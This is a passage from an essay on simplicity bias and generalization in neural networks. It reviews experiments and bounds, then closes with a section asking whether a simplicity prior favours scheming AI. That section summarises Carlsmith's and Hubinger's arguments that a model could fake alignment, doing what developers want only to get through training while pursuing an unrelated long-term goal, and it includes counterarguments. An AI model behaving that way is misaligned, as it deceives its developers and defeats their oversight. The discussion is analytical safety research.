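Teney and colleagues conclude that the usual simplicity bias works very well on average but is not the best choice for every task. Their results are stronger evidence against a universal preference for smooth functions than against a preference for short descriptions. Modular addition, like parity, has a very short program, but its output jumps abruptly, so a network that prefers functions with little variation can be badly suited to it.

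The best strength can even differ between uses of the same image model. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They measured its preference for simplicity by comparing its sensitivity to gradual changes across an image with its sensitivity to fine detail. Versions with a stronger preference for gradual changes did better on images unlike those in the training set but were more easily fooled by images an attacker had altered.

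Other recent work suggests that many networks would benefit from a stronger preference for simplicity. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) approximated networks' outputs along lines between inputs with polynomials, and measured complexity by how much the approximation relied on high powers. Among image networks trained with various settings, those with lower complexity tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Penalizing high powers during training also improved generalization in image and text classification and in reinforcement learning. The penalty discourages sharp bends in the outputs, so the improvement is evidence that smoothness helps, but a smooth function can still take many bits to describe.

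## Could the data or the training procedure supply the preference?

The data and the training procedure can supply part of the preference. In several experiments, gradient descent found networks that predicted better than networks chosen at random from those that fit the data. But the randomly chosen networks already predicted far better than chance, so much of the preference comes from the prior at random weights. The data can outweigh a preference for simplicity when one function fits the training labels better than another, but not when both fit them equally well.

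### Is gradient descent a random draw from the posterior?

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) compares a function's posterior probability with the probability that stochastic gradient descent, starting from random weights, ends at that function. If the two agree, gradient descent adds no preference of its own.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images, and stopped each run as soon as the network fitted every label. They repeated the training a million times and, for comparison, drew a million samples from the posterior of an infinitely wide network. They defined a network's function as the list of labels it gives to 100 test images, so there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions.

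The average function has a posterior probability of about 10^-30, but the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total probability under both gradient descent and posterior sampling. For these functions, the two methods' probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. Gradient descent had an average error of 1.88%, slightly worse than the posterior's 1.61%.

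Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a text network on film reviews, and for several variants of gradient descent. They conclude that the prior is the main reason these networks generalize and that the choice of optimizer has a secondary effect.

The comparison covers only functions common enough to appear in the samples. It also uses the posterior of an infinitely wide network, and in the main experiment that posterior required outputs close to −1 or +1, not just the correct sign. Guess and check is less strict, because it accepts a network that gets the training labels right by a tiny margin. The agreement is therefore good evidence about wide networks that fit their labels by a wide margin, but it doesn't establish how gradient descent compares with guess and check in an ordinary network.

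### Guess and check with a few images

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, trained real networks with two methods that use no gradients, pattern search and guess-and-check. With few training examples, both reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. These results were the original case for the volume hypothesis.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this result to an unusual initialization, in which Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the training loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training stops with the boundary between the classes still close to those images.

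Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of zeros and sevens. With large initial weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initial scale, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The scale made no difference to guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive number doesn't change which label has the higher output.

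They also ran gradient descent starting from weights already found by guess-and-check. These networks already fit all the training labels, but further training made almost all of them predict better. So the networks that predict best must occupy a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data, which contradicts the volume hypothesis for training sets this small.

Widening the networks improved gradient descent but hardly affected guess and check, and random weights remained about as likely to fit the data. Adding layers made guess and check worse and either hurt gradient descent or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent and the harm from depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general. The compute needed for guess and check grows exponentially with the number of labels, so they could use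 at most 32 training images.

The prior over random weights accounts for most of the improvement over chance, even in this experiment, which is usually cited against it. A coin flip would classify 50% of the zeros and sevens correctly. Guess and check beat that by 33 percentage points, and properly initialized gradient descent beat it by 46.

### Larger training sets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, estimated volumes with methods that physicists use to simulate molecules, instead of guess and check. They call the logarithm of a volume its entropy, as in physics. On four tasks, they found that the networks occupying the most volume at low training loss generally predicted better than networks trained by conventional methods such as stochastic gradient descent. The advantage was greater in narrow networks. Modern networks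 are usually wide, and according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, the advantage disappeared in one of the examples when the network was wide enough.

Gradient descent can even do much worse than a random choice. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it predicts well on new data. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) compare this to a liquid that cools too fast and gets stuck as glass. They found that gradient descent can trap such networks in solutions that generalize badly, and that high-volume solutions have a larger advantage here than in the earlier study. An experimental optimizer based on their volume estimates removed the delay.

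*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* suggests that the studies reached different results because Peleg and Hein used very small training sets and Yang and colleagues used larger ones. To test sizes in between, it estimates volumes for networks trained on 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Every weight is either −1 or +1, so "volume" is the number of weight settings. The smallest network has 75,958 weights, so checking every setting is impossible.

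The method, Wang-Landau sampling, is a random walk through the weight settings that flips a few weights at a time. It keeps a table that estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and each visit to a combination raises its estimate. The walk always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate but often rejects a move to one with a higher one. It therefore eventually visits common combinations no more often than rare ones, and the table's entries become proportional to the true counts. Some of these walks took more than 600 hours.

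Settings chosen at random from those that fit all the training labels would almost always have close to the same test accuracy. The table compares this accuracy with that of trained networks for the smallest architecture.

| Images | Training set size | Random choice | Gradient descent on all data at once | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
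| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three architectures on both datasets. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* concludes that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. It also presents the volume hypothesis as a consequence of a simplicity preference, not a rival explanation. The prior over functions exists before anyone chooses a target, but whether a network generalizes well depends on that choice.

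The shrinking gap in accuracy is less decisive than it looks, because any two accuracies must converge as they approach 100%. On MNIST, a random choice made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing images, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So the gap on MNIST shrinks when measured by accuracy but grows when measured by the ratio of errors, and at these sizes there is no sign that a random choice is about to catch up.

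In every case, both forms of gradient descent did better with 300 images than a random choice did with 600, so they helped more than doubling the data. With 30 images, they helped less than a tenfold increase in data, since a random choice with 300 images always did better.

In the earlier calculation for the small Inception network, the exponent a had to exceed about 0.997. If gradient descent helps as much as doubling the data, the prior could be only slightly weaker, with a threshold of about 0.994. For a = 0.9 to be enough, gradient descent would have to help as much as increasing the data about 32-fold. Experiments with at most 600 images don't show an effect that large, but they can't rule one out in a network of this size. In the tanh networks with a weakened preference, gradient descent did not make up for the weak prior.

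Theory also supports the view that good generalization doesn't require gradient descent. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem about random networks to ReLU networks of any depth with continuous weights. If a network of width w and depth d explains the labels, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error rate of at most about

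wdWD / n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The large network has about W²D weights, so the bound grows more slowly than the number of weights. Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels that the network must fit. If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound settles at about Wε. For a network 1,000 units wide, that is useful only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong. Neither bound implies that gradient descent can't do better than a random choice.

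### The same prior with different training

A more direct way to isolate the training procedure is to change how training proceeds without changing the prior over functions. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, although their aim was to measure how much of the initial preference survives training. They trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and varied only the overall scale of its initial weights, by a factor of 25.

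With stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment), every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap of about 26 points.

Das and colleagues describe the spread in accuracy as a memory of the initialization. But the initial scale should have very little effect on which functions random weights compute, because their networks use batch normalization, which rescales the signals after each layer to a standard size and so cancels the scale of the weights before it. If the prior is nearly the same in all these networks, so is the posterior, and the difference in accuracy must come from the training procedure. Gradient descent with a low learning rate, started from large weights, evidently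 does not sample from that posterior.

Other training settings reduced or removed the effect. With Adam and two related optimizers, which adapt the size of each step, the spread was between 4.0 and 4.7 points. A tenfold higher learning rate combined with a penalty on large weights reduced it to 0.3 points. With a standard, well-tuned recipe, the spread was zero and test accuracy was 94.2%. According to Das and colleagues, the number of passes through the data matters less than the accumulated effect of step size, batch size and any penalty on large weights.

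The experiment shows that two training procedures can fit the same labels with the same architecture and differ by more than 20 points on new images, so on photographs the training procedure is sometimes more than a minor influence. The results don't depend on the initial scale, but this doesn't show that training erases the prior over functions, because the scale barely affects that prior.

### When a complex feature is worth its bits

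The data can also change which function a network prefers. The analysis of guess and check rules out any function that gets a label wrong. But real features are often only partly reliable, so a learner has to weigh a feature's simplicity against its mistakes.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model this choice as a two-part code. The first part describes a rule for predicting labels, and the second part records the labels with the help of that rule. If the rule takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of h bits of uncertainty per label, the total for N examples is

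L + N × h.

The best compressor uses the rule with the lowest total of bits to describe the rule and bits to encode the labels given the rule. It uses a complex rule instead of a simple one when the complex rule saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least five. Each digit is printed in red or green, and the color matches the correct answer 75% of the time. The shape always gives the correct answer. Let the color rule take 20 bits and the shape rule 2,000 bits (both numbers are invented for illustration). A rule that is right 75% of the time leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, so the totals are

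color: 20 + 0.81N

shape: 2,000.

With 1,000 examples, the color rule takes 831 bits in total, far fewer than the shape rule. The totals are equal at about 2,440 examples, and with 3,000 the shape rule's total is more than 450 bits smaller. If color were right 90% of the time, only 0.47 bits per label would remain to be encoded, and the totals would be equal at about 4,220 examples.

The same calculation works with a prior of strength a. A rule's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability, 2^(-aL), times the probability it gives to the labels, 2^(-Nh). The number of examples at which the learner switches, computed above, is therefore multiplied by a, which gives about 1,220 for a = 1/2. With a weaker preference for simplicity, the learner needs less data to adopt the complex feature.

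Marty and colleagues tested the model on a task of this kind. Small networks relied on color when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many. The networks switched gradually, whereas an ideal compressor would switch abruptly, but the change was centered near the predicted training-set size.

In a second version of the task, more data made the networks less reliable. Two color codes with opposite meanings were equally common, so color alone was uninformative. Shape disagreed with 15% of the labels. A strip of pixels at the edge of each image showed which color code applied, but using it required memorizing 100 random patterns. Networks relied on shape with intermediate amounts of data and switched to the memorized patterns when there was enough data to outweigh the added complexity. They would then fail on images with unfamiliar patterns. Adding more patterns delayed the switch,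 as the model predicts.

Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated closely (0.976), but this isn't an independent measurement of a. Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's description length by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and adding up the extra prediction loss before the networks had learned it. By this measure, a simple feature is one that the network learns quickly. The description lengths are therefore measured in the network's own code, in which a = 1 almost by definition. The experiment does show that learning curves for separate features predict which feature a network will use when several are available.

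The example also shows that training data can reverse the preference only by including images on which the two rules disagree. If color matched the correct answer in every training image, both rules would leave zero bits of uncertainty per label, and the color rule would still take 1,980 fewer bits to describe, however many images there were.

### A price that rises with the logarithm of the data

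In the two-part code, the length of a rule's description doesn't depend on the number of examples, but for networks with continuous weights it grows slowly, because more data require more precise weights. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes this growth for models in which many weight settings make the same predictions.

Near a solution, the weight settings whose average loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε form a region. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. If the model has d weights and each affects the predictions in its own way, the region is an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Each weight that has no effect on the predictions lowers λ by 1/2, and more complicated redundancy can also lower it. A comment on beren's *Thoughts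 on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* describes much of the theory as an analysis of how this volume changes with ε.

With n examples, the posterior reduces the probability of a weight setting by a factor of e^(−n × excess loss). Only settings with an excess loss of up to about 1/n keep much of their probability. Setting ε = 1/n gives the solution a posterior mass proportional to

n^(−λ) × e^(−nL),

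where L is now the solution's own average loss.

The first factor is polynomial in the number of examples, n, but exponential in λ, since n^(−λ) equals 2^(−λ log2 n). With 10,000 examples, each additional unit of λ reduces a solution's mass by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 bits, so a solution whose λ is higher by 10 has 10^40 times less mass if its loss is the same.

For two solutions with equal loss, the advantage of the simpler one grows with the amount of data. If their λ values differ by 2, the simpler one is favored by a factor of 10,000 with 100 examples and a trillion with a million examples. This is consistent with the earlier result that data don't change the relative probabilities of the functions that fit them, because a solution here is a whole region of weights that compute slightly different functions. Additional data exclude more of the region around the solution with the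 higher λ.

When the complex solution has a lower loss, it eventually wins, as in the two-part code, because its advantage grows in proportion to n while its penalty grows only with the logarithm of n. If its λ is higher by 100 and its average loss is lower by 0.1 natural-log units, it overtakes the simpler solution at about 9,100 examples.

The learning coefficient, λ, depends on the data distribution and on how much the predictions change when the weights do, so it differs from description length. A mechanism with redundancy can therefore have a lower λ than one that has a shorter description but fails when its weights change slightly. This is related to the older idea that flat minima, where the loss stays low over a wide region of weights, generalize better. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) consider that tendency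 fairly robust despite some counterexamples.

Watanabe's formula applies to the posterior when n is large. Nobody has derived an equivalent for gradient descent. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, gradient descent regularly found solutions that a draw from the posterior would almost always miss.

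## Does the argument apply to large language models?

The argument mostly doesn't apply to pretraining. A large language model learns from far more text than its weights can store, so the data could determine a good predictor of ordinary text even without a preference for simple functions. That preference still matters in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which use much less data. But they start from a trained model, so the preference measured in networks with random weights doesn't carry over directly.

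### How much a model can store

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, uses text from the web and other sources. In the earlier calculation, *a* could be below 1 by at most about the ratio of the number of bits in the training labels to the number of bits in the longest function description, which was about 0.003 for the small Inception network.

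In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the storage capacity of small language models by training them on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a trained model can encode them in fewer bits only if it has memorized something about them. Morris and colleagues added sequences until the total number of memorized bits stopped rising, which happened at about 3.6 bits per weight for models with 100,000 to 20 million weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may miss ways to store more.

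Other estimates are mostly lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight in another family of small models. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per weight for facts that appear 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit for facts that appear 100 times.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, put a typical model's loss at about 2 natural-log units (nats) per token, or 2.9 bits. At that rate, the training text contains about 43 trillion bits, while the model can store about 29 billion. The table compares this run with the Inception network and with a language model trained on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes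 the best use of a fixed computing budget.

| Training run | Data per weight (bits) | Data ÷ 3.6 bits per weight | Data ÷ bits used to write each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, 50,000 images | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Language model, 20 tokens per weight | 58 | 16 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 5,400 | 1,500 | 340 |

(The figure of 3.6 bits comes from language models, so it is only a rough guide for Inception.)

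Once the ratio is above 1, the threshold no longer constrains a, and even a uniform prior meets it. We can check this without the toy model. The Llama model's weights take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, so it can compute at most 2^(128 billion) functions, and a uniform prior would give each of them a probability of at least 2^(−128 billion). As noted earlier, the total log loss of a mixture of predictors exceeds that of a member with weight w by at most −log2 w bits. If a learner averaged over all these functions under the uniform prior, its loss over the whole training text would exceed that of the best function by at most 128 billion bits, or less than 0.01 bits per token. No computer could run this learner, but the bound shows that there is enough data for a uniform prior to suffice.

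The random-label experiment would also fail here, because if we replaced the 15 trillion tokens with random ones from a vocabulary of 50,000, the model could memorize only about one token in 8,000. So the older explanation of generalization, based on limited capacity, works again for pretraining.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, test performance got worse as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer memorize each example has to share information between examples, which leads to generalization. Text contains a lot of unpredictable detail, and fitting this noise hurts even a learner with a suitable preference, so the models may have had a useful preference even while they still had room to memorize.

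### What the average leaves out

The guarantee for a uniform prior covers only the average loss, so the learner could lose all of its 128 billion bits on a small part of the text. Guessing a token at random loses about 15.6 bits, so the learner could guess blindly on 8 billion tokens, about one in 1,800, and still meet the guarantee. Real models do much better than blind guessing on subjects far rarer than that, so they must have some useful preference, though the calculation doesn't show how strong it is.

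With so much training text, a small improvement in prediction can outweigh a large increase in complexity. In the two-part code of Marty and colleagues, a mechanism that takes a million extra bits to describe makes up for that length if it saves one bit on each of a million tokens, which is one token in 15 million. When two functions predict the text equally well, the choice between them still depends on the prior and the training procedure.

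Whether a language model counts as overparameterized also depends on whether we count documents or tokens as training examples. Finzi and colleagues note that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Tokens in the same document are closely related, and a model that predicts them well might still do badly on a new document. The choice of unit greatly affects the guarantees researchers can prove.

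### Guarantees from compressed size

For a model with a file of C bits and m independent training examples, the bound described earlier limits the gap between training loss and expected loss on new examples to about

Δ × √(C ln 2 / 2m),

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss. The gap is therefore proportional to √(C/m), and compressing the model to a quarter of its size halves it. For language models there are two complications. The loss can be arbitrarily large when a model gives the correct token almost no probability, so researchers mix the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing. And the tokens aren't independent.

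Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoided the second complication by treating each document as one example. For an ordinary GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the bound was far worse than random guessing. They then trained a version designed for compression. It started from random weights reproducible from a short seed, and training adjusted at most 200,000 numbers, which determined all the changes to the weights. This gave the first useful guarantee for a language model, but the compressible model's loss on new text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

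A year later, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count every token as a data point. This let them use ordinary pretrained models, compressed only by rounding the weights. For the LLaMA2 models, they evaluated versions rounded to 2 bits per weight on 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | What counts as an example | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Random guessing |
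|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ordinary | document | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, trained for compression | document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, rounded after training | token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The guarantee is weaker for the largest model because its file is ten times as big as the 7-billion-parameter model's, which makes the gap about three times as large.

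Counting tokens improves the guarantee but limits it to the contexts in the training text. It covers only what would happen if someone drew the next token again in each of those contexts. Lotfi and colleagues answer that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, so memorizing the ones that occurred isn't enough. They also estimated the loss on redrawn tokens for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found that it closely tracked the models' accuracy on other tasks. That makes this loss informative, but the guarantee still doesn't cover new contexts.

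The LLaMA2 results also provide little evidence about simplicity. At 2 bits per weight, every 7-billion-weight model takes up about 14 billion bits, apart from small savings from further compression, so a prior of 2^(−C) is almost uniform over the possible files. The bound works because 14 billion bits is small compared with 1.2 trillion tokens, and it would work just as well if the rounded weights computed complicated functions.

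Finzi and colleagues proved a tighter bound, in which the largest term is proportional to C/m instead of its square root. For a model with 20 tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, it gives a gap of about 1.8 nats per token, compared with a loss of about 11 for random guessing. Nearly all of the gap comes from terms that shrink as the amount of text per weight grows. At Llama 3's ratio of 1,875 tokens per weight, these terms would add up to about 0.06 nats, less than the roughly 0.1 they allow for rounding the weights.

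Finzi and colleagues also used the speed at which the training loss fell to estimate how much information their test models had absorbed. That amount grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so larger models stored less per weight. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the models are so compressible.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) achieves the most efficient compression so far. It describes a "student" model by recording how to train it. The student generates numbered candidate training texts, a stronger "teacher" model selects one, and the code records only that text's number. The student then trains on the selected text, and the process repeats. When the student's predictions already match the teacher's, almost any candidate will do, so the choice takes very few bits to record. Anyone with the same starting weights and random numbers can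 rebuild the student from the recorded choices.

For models trained at the compute-optimal ratio, the code takes about 1 bit per weight, although they see about 58 bits of text per weight. At equal loss, larger models have shorter codes. These models have therefore learned functions much simpler than their weights could express, at least in this description language. The language includes the random starting weights and gradient descent, so a model counts as simple if little information is needed to train it. As in Marty and colleagues' experiments, simplicity is measured with the network's own code rather than an independent measure such as Lempel-Ziv.

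Guarantees based on little data remain weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) obtained a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 small from 200,000 calibration samples, which is barely better than guessing. With 32,000 samples, the bound was useless.

### What "soft" means

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on most of these bounds, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that they already explain the behavior that seemed to require a new theory. Wilson thinks a soft preference for simple functions makes it unnecessary to follow the textbook advice of restricting the set of functions a model can represent.

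Wilson illustrates this with polynomials. A 15th-order polynomial can fit a small dataset in many ways, most of them erratic. If training penalizes each coefficient, with larger penalties for higher powers, it fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's tests, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one, for every amount of data and every target.

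A soft preference can be weak or strong. In that test, the penalty on the coefficient of x^j grew as j². In another of Wilson's demonstrations, with a 150th-order polynomial, it grew as 2^j. Both preferences are soft because they exclude nothing, but the second is far stronger for high powers.

The bounds for neural networks typically use a prior of about 2^(−K), which is a = 1, and a weaker preference for simplicity would make them useless. Suppose a model with 124 million weights compresses to 200,000 bits, while the longest files the prior covers have 2 billion. At a = 0.9, the model's complexity term in the bound would rise from 200,000 bits to about 200 million, because nearly all the prior probability would go to long files. The bound on the gap between training and test error would then be about 32 times as large. So the "soft" preference these bounds require can be as strong as the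 near-exponential preference that Mingard and colleagues measured.

However, the prior in a bound doesn't have to be the network's own. The exponent is 1 because there are 2^C possible files of C bits, so their average probability can't exceed 2^(−C). An analyst who wants a guarantee for every compressible model has to use a prior that gives each file a probability close to this limit.

Wilson's position is therefore compatible with a near-exponential prior over functions, and also with a weaker one under which networks happen to end up compressible. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to be more biased toward compressible solutions, and suggests that flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, take up more of the volume as networks grow. Wilson also plays down the role of gradient descent, partly because of the guess-and-check results of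 Chiang and colleagues, which Peleg and Hein traced largely to an unusual initialization. Wilson's claim about where the bias comes from depends on that evidence, unlike the claim that known bounds apply to large networks.

### Starting from a trained model

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on examples of the behavior they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. When a program marks each answer right or wrong, the reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt.

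These stages can put a model back in the regime that the argument describes. If developers trained the 8-billion-weight model on 100,000 yes/no judgments, the data would contain 100,000 bits, while the model's capacity is 29 billion bits. If this training started from random weights, the threshold on a would be about 0.999996. But the model has already learned a great deal about language and the world, which may include most of what it needs for the new task.

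Lotfi and colleagues measured the benefit of this head start by fine-tuning two copies of GPT-2, one pretrained and one with random weights, adjusting the same number of values in each. For recognizing whether two questions mean the same thing, the error rate was guaranteed to be at most 35% for the pretrained copy and 72% for the random one. For judging whether sentences are grammatical, the limits were 39% and 53%. Guessing gives an error rate of 50% on both tasks, so only the pretrained copy had a useful guarantee.

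Fine-tuning also changes what the prior means, because the weights are not drawn at random beforehand. According to *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the natural choice is a distribution centered on the pretrained model, so that the penalty on a fine-tuned model measures how far its behavior has moved. The relevant description length is that of the *change*, given the pretrained model. Specifying "Answer in French" from scratch would take an enormous description, because it would have to include the French language, but it may take very little for a model that already knows French.

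If training sampled from the posterior, the original prior would still matter after fine-tuning. The posterior after pretraining would become the prior for fine-tuning, and two functions that fit all the data equally well would keep the same relative probability they had under random weights. Actual fine-tuning adjusts a single network, and a small amount of later data can override a much larger amount of earlier data. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA2 had weaker guarantees for predicting ordinary text than the original versions, and concluded that fine-tuning for dialogue had made them worse at predicting such text. A learner that weighed all its data together would be unlikely to lose accuracy on trillions of tokens in order to fit a much smaller set of dialogues.

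Measuring *a* with random weights isn't enough to determine which of two fine-tuned functions is more probable, because their probabilities also depend on what the pretrained model already computes and on which changes gradient descent makes easily.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies the prior 2^(−K) directly to the change that reinforcement learning makes to a pretrained model. With 10,000 training problems, many sampled answers per problem and 95% confidence, its formula guarantees a generalization gap of at most about 6 percentage points for a change that takes 100 bits to describe, and about 19 points for one that takes 1,000 bits. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far too many parameters for such a guarantee.

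They therefore trained teacher models with standard reinforcement learning and then trained students to imitate them. Each student could change only a few numbers, sometimes just one, and each number controlled a fixed pattern of changes across the weights. The students kept 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning, and their changes were on average about 15,000 times more compressible than the teachers'. The guaranteed accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries was within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

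This is strong evidence that a very small change to a pretrained model can produce most of what reinforcement learning adds on these tasks. It doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning makes such a small change, because the bound applies only to the student. The teacher's changes could have taken far more bits to describe.

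## What would a simpler goal be worth under each view?

The value of a simpler goal depends almost entirely on how the prior converts description length into probability. If the prior falls as 2^(-K), where K is the description length in bits, a goal that is 50 bits shorter makes a model about 10^15 times as likely. If the prior falls as a power of K, the same saving makes almost no difference. We therefore need to know how the prior depends on K before we can infer much about how likely scheming is from an estimate of how many bits a schemer saves.

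### Why a schemer's goal can be simple

Power helps with almost any long-term goal, so a very wide variety of goals could motivate scheming. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a non-schemer needs a much more specific goal to do as well in training as a schemer.

Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, works this out in more detail. Hubinger assumes that training is so thorough that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can do well. Three kinds of model would then get perfect scores:

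- a model that has the developers' objective as its own goal
- a model whose goal is to find out what the developers want and do it
- a schemer, which has some unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and does what the developers want only to get through training

All three behave identically during training, so the training data can't tell them apart. To compare their description lengths, Hubinger divides a model into a world model (what it knows), an optimization procedure (how it finds plans) and a goal:

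K(model) = K(world model) + K(optimizer) + K(goal).

Every kind of model needs about the same knowledge and planning ability, so only the last term differs. A model with the developers' objective built in must store all of it. A model that finds out what the developers want needs a rule that leads to the right answer in every case, and short rules can fail. Hubinger's example is a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother, which goes wrong if a person raises it. A schemer's goal can stay short however complicated the developers' objective becomes, so Hubinger concludes that the schemer is the simplest of the three when that objective is complicated enough.

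The schemer still has to know what the developers want, but it can work this out from its world model while it runs. This takes more computation but doesn't add to its description length. Hubinger accepts that a preference for fast computation would count against schemers, but doesn't expect it to help much, because models that can do more computation tend to generalize better.

Hubinger doesn't claim that real models will divide neatly into three parts. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that they probably won't, because planning machinery that works for any goal has to keep a lot of information that the current goal doesn't need. If a model has no separate goal, it is unclear what it would mean for a simpler goal to save bits.

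### A goal as a pointer

Carlsmith estimates an upper limit on how much a complicated concept such as honesty adds to the length of a non-schemer's goal. If a trillion-weight model uses 1% of its weights to store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million weights. A schemer saves less than that, because it still needs a good understanding of honesty to appear honest.

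A goal's simplicity depends on how much *extra* description is needed to turn a concept the model already has into its goal. This is also true in fine-tuning. Hubinger uses the term "pointer" for a short instruction to pursue something in the world model.

Carlsmith illustrates pointers with a numbered database of concepts. "Pleasure" might be number 15, and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, number 125,355. In binary, 15 takes four digits and 125,355 takes 17, so pointing to pleasure takes 13 fewer bits. Carlsmith sees no strong reason to expect that a concept that is simple to store is also simple to point to. The argument doesn't need that assumption, as long as some concepts are easier to turn into goals than others. If the developers' goal is number 12,634 and some goal that motivates scheming is among the first 100, the pointer to the schemer's goal is at least seven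 bits shorter.

Robert Kirk, in a comment on Hubinger's talk, suggests that having a simpler goal might not make a schemer simpler overall than a non-schemer. To do well in training, a schemer has to plan around what the developers want, so its world model must contain a pointer to their objective. A non-schemer could use the same pointer as its goal. If Kirk is right, simplicity favors neither model, however strong the simplicity bias is. On Hubinger's account, the schemer reconstructs the objective whenever it needs it, so its weights don't have to contain the pointer.

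### Fifty bits

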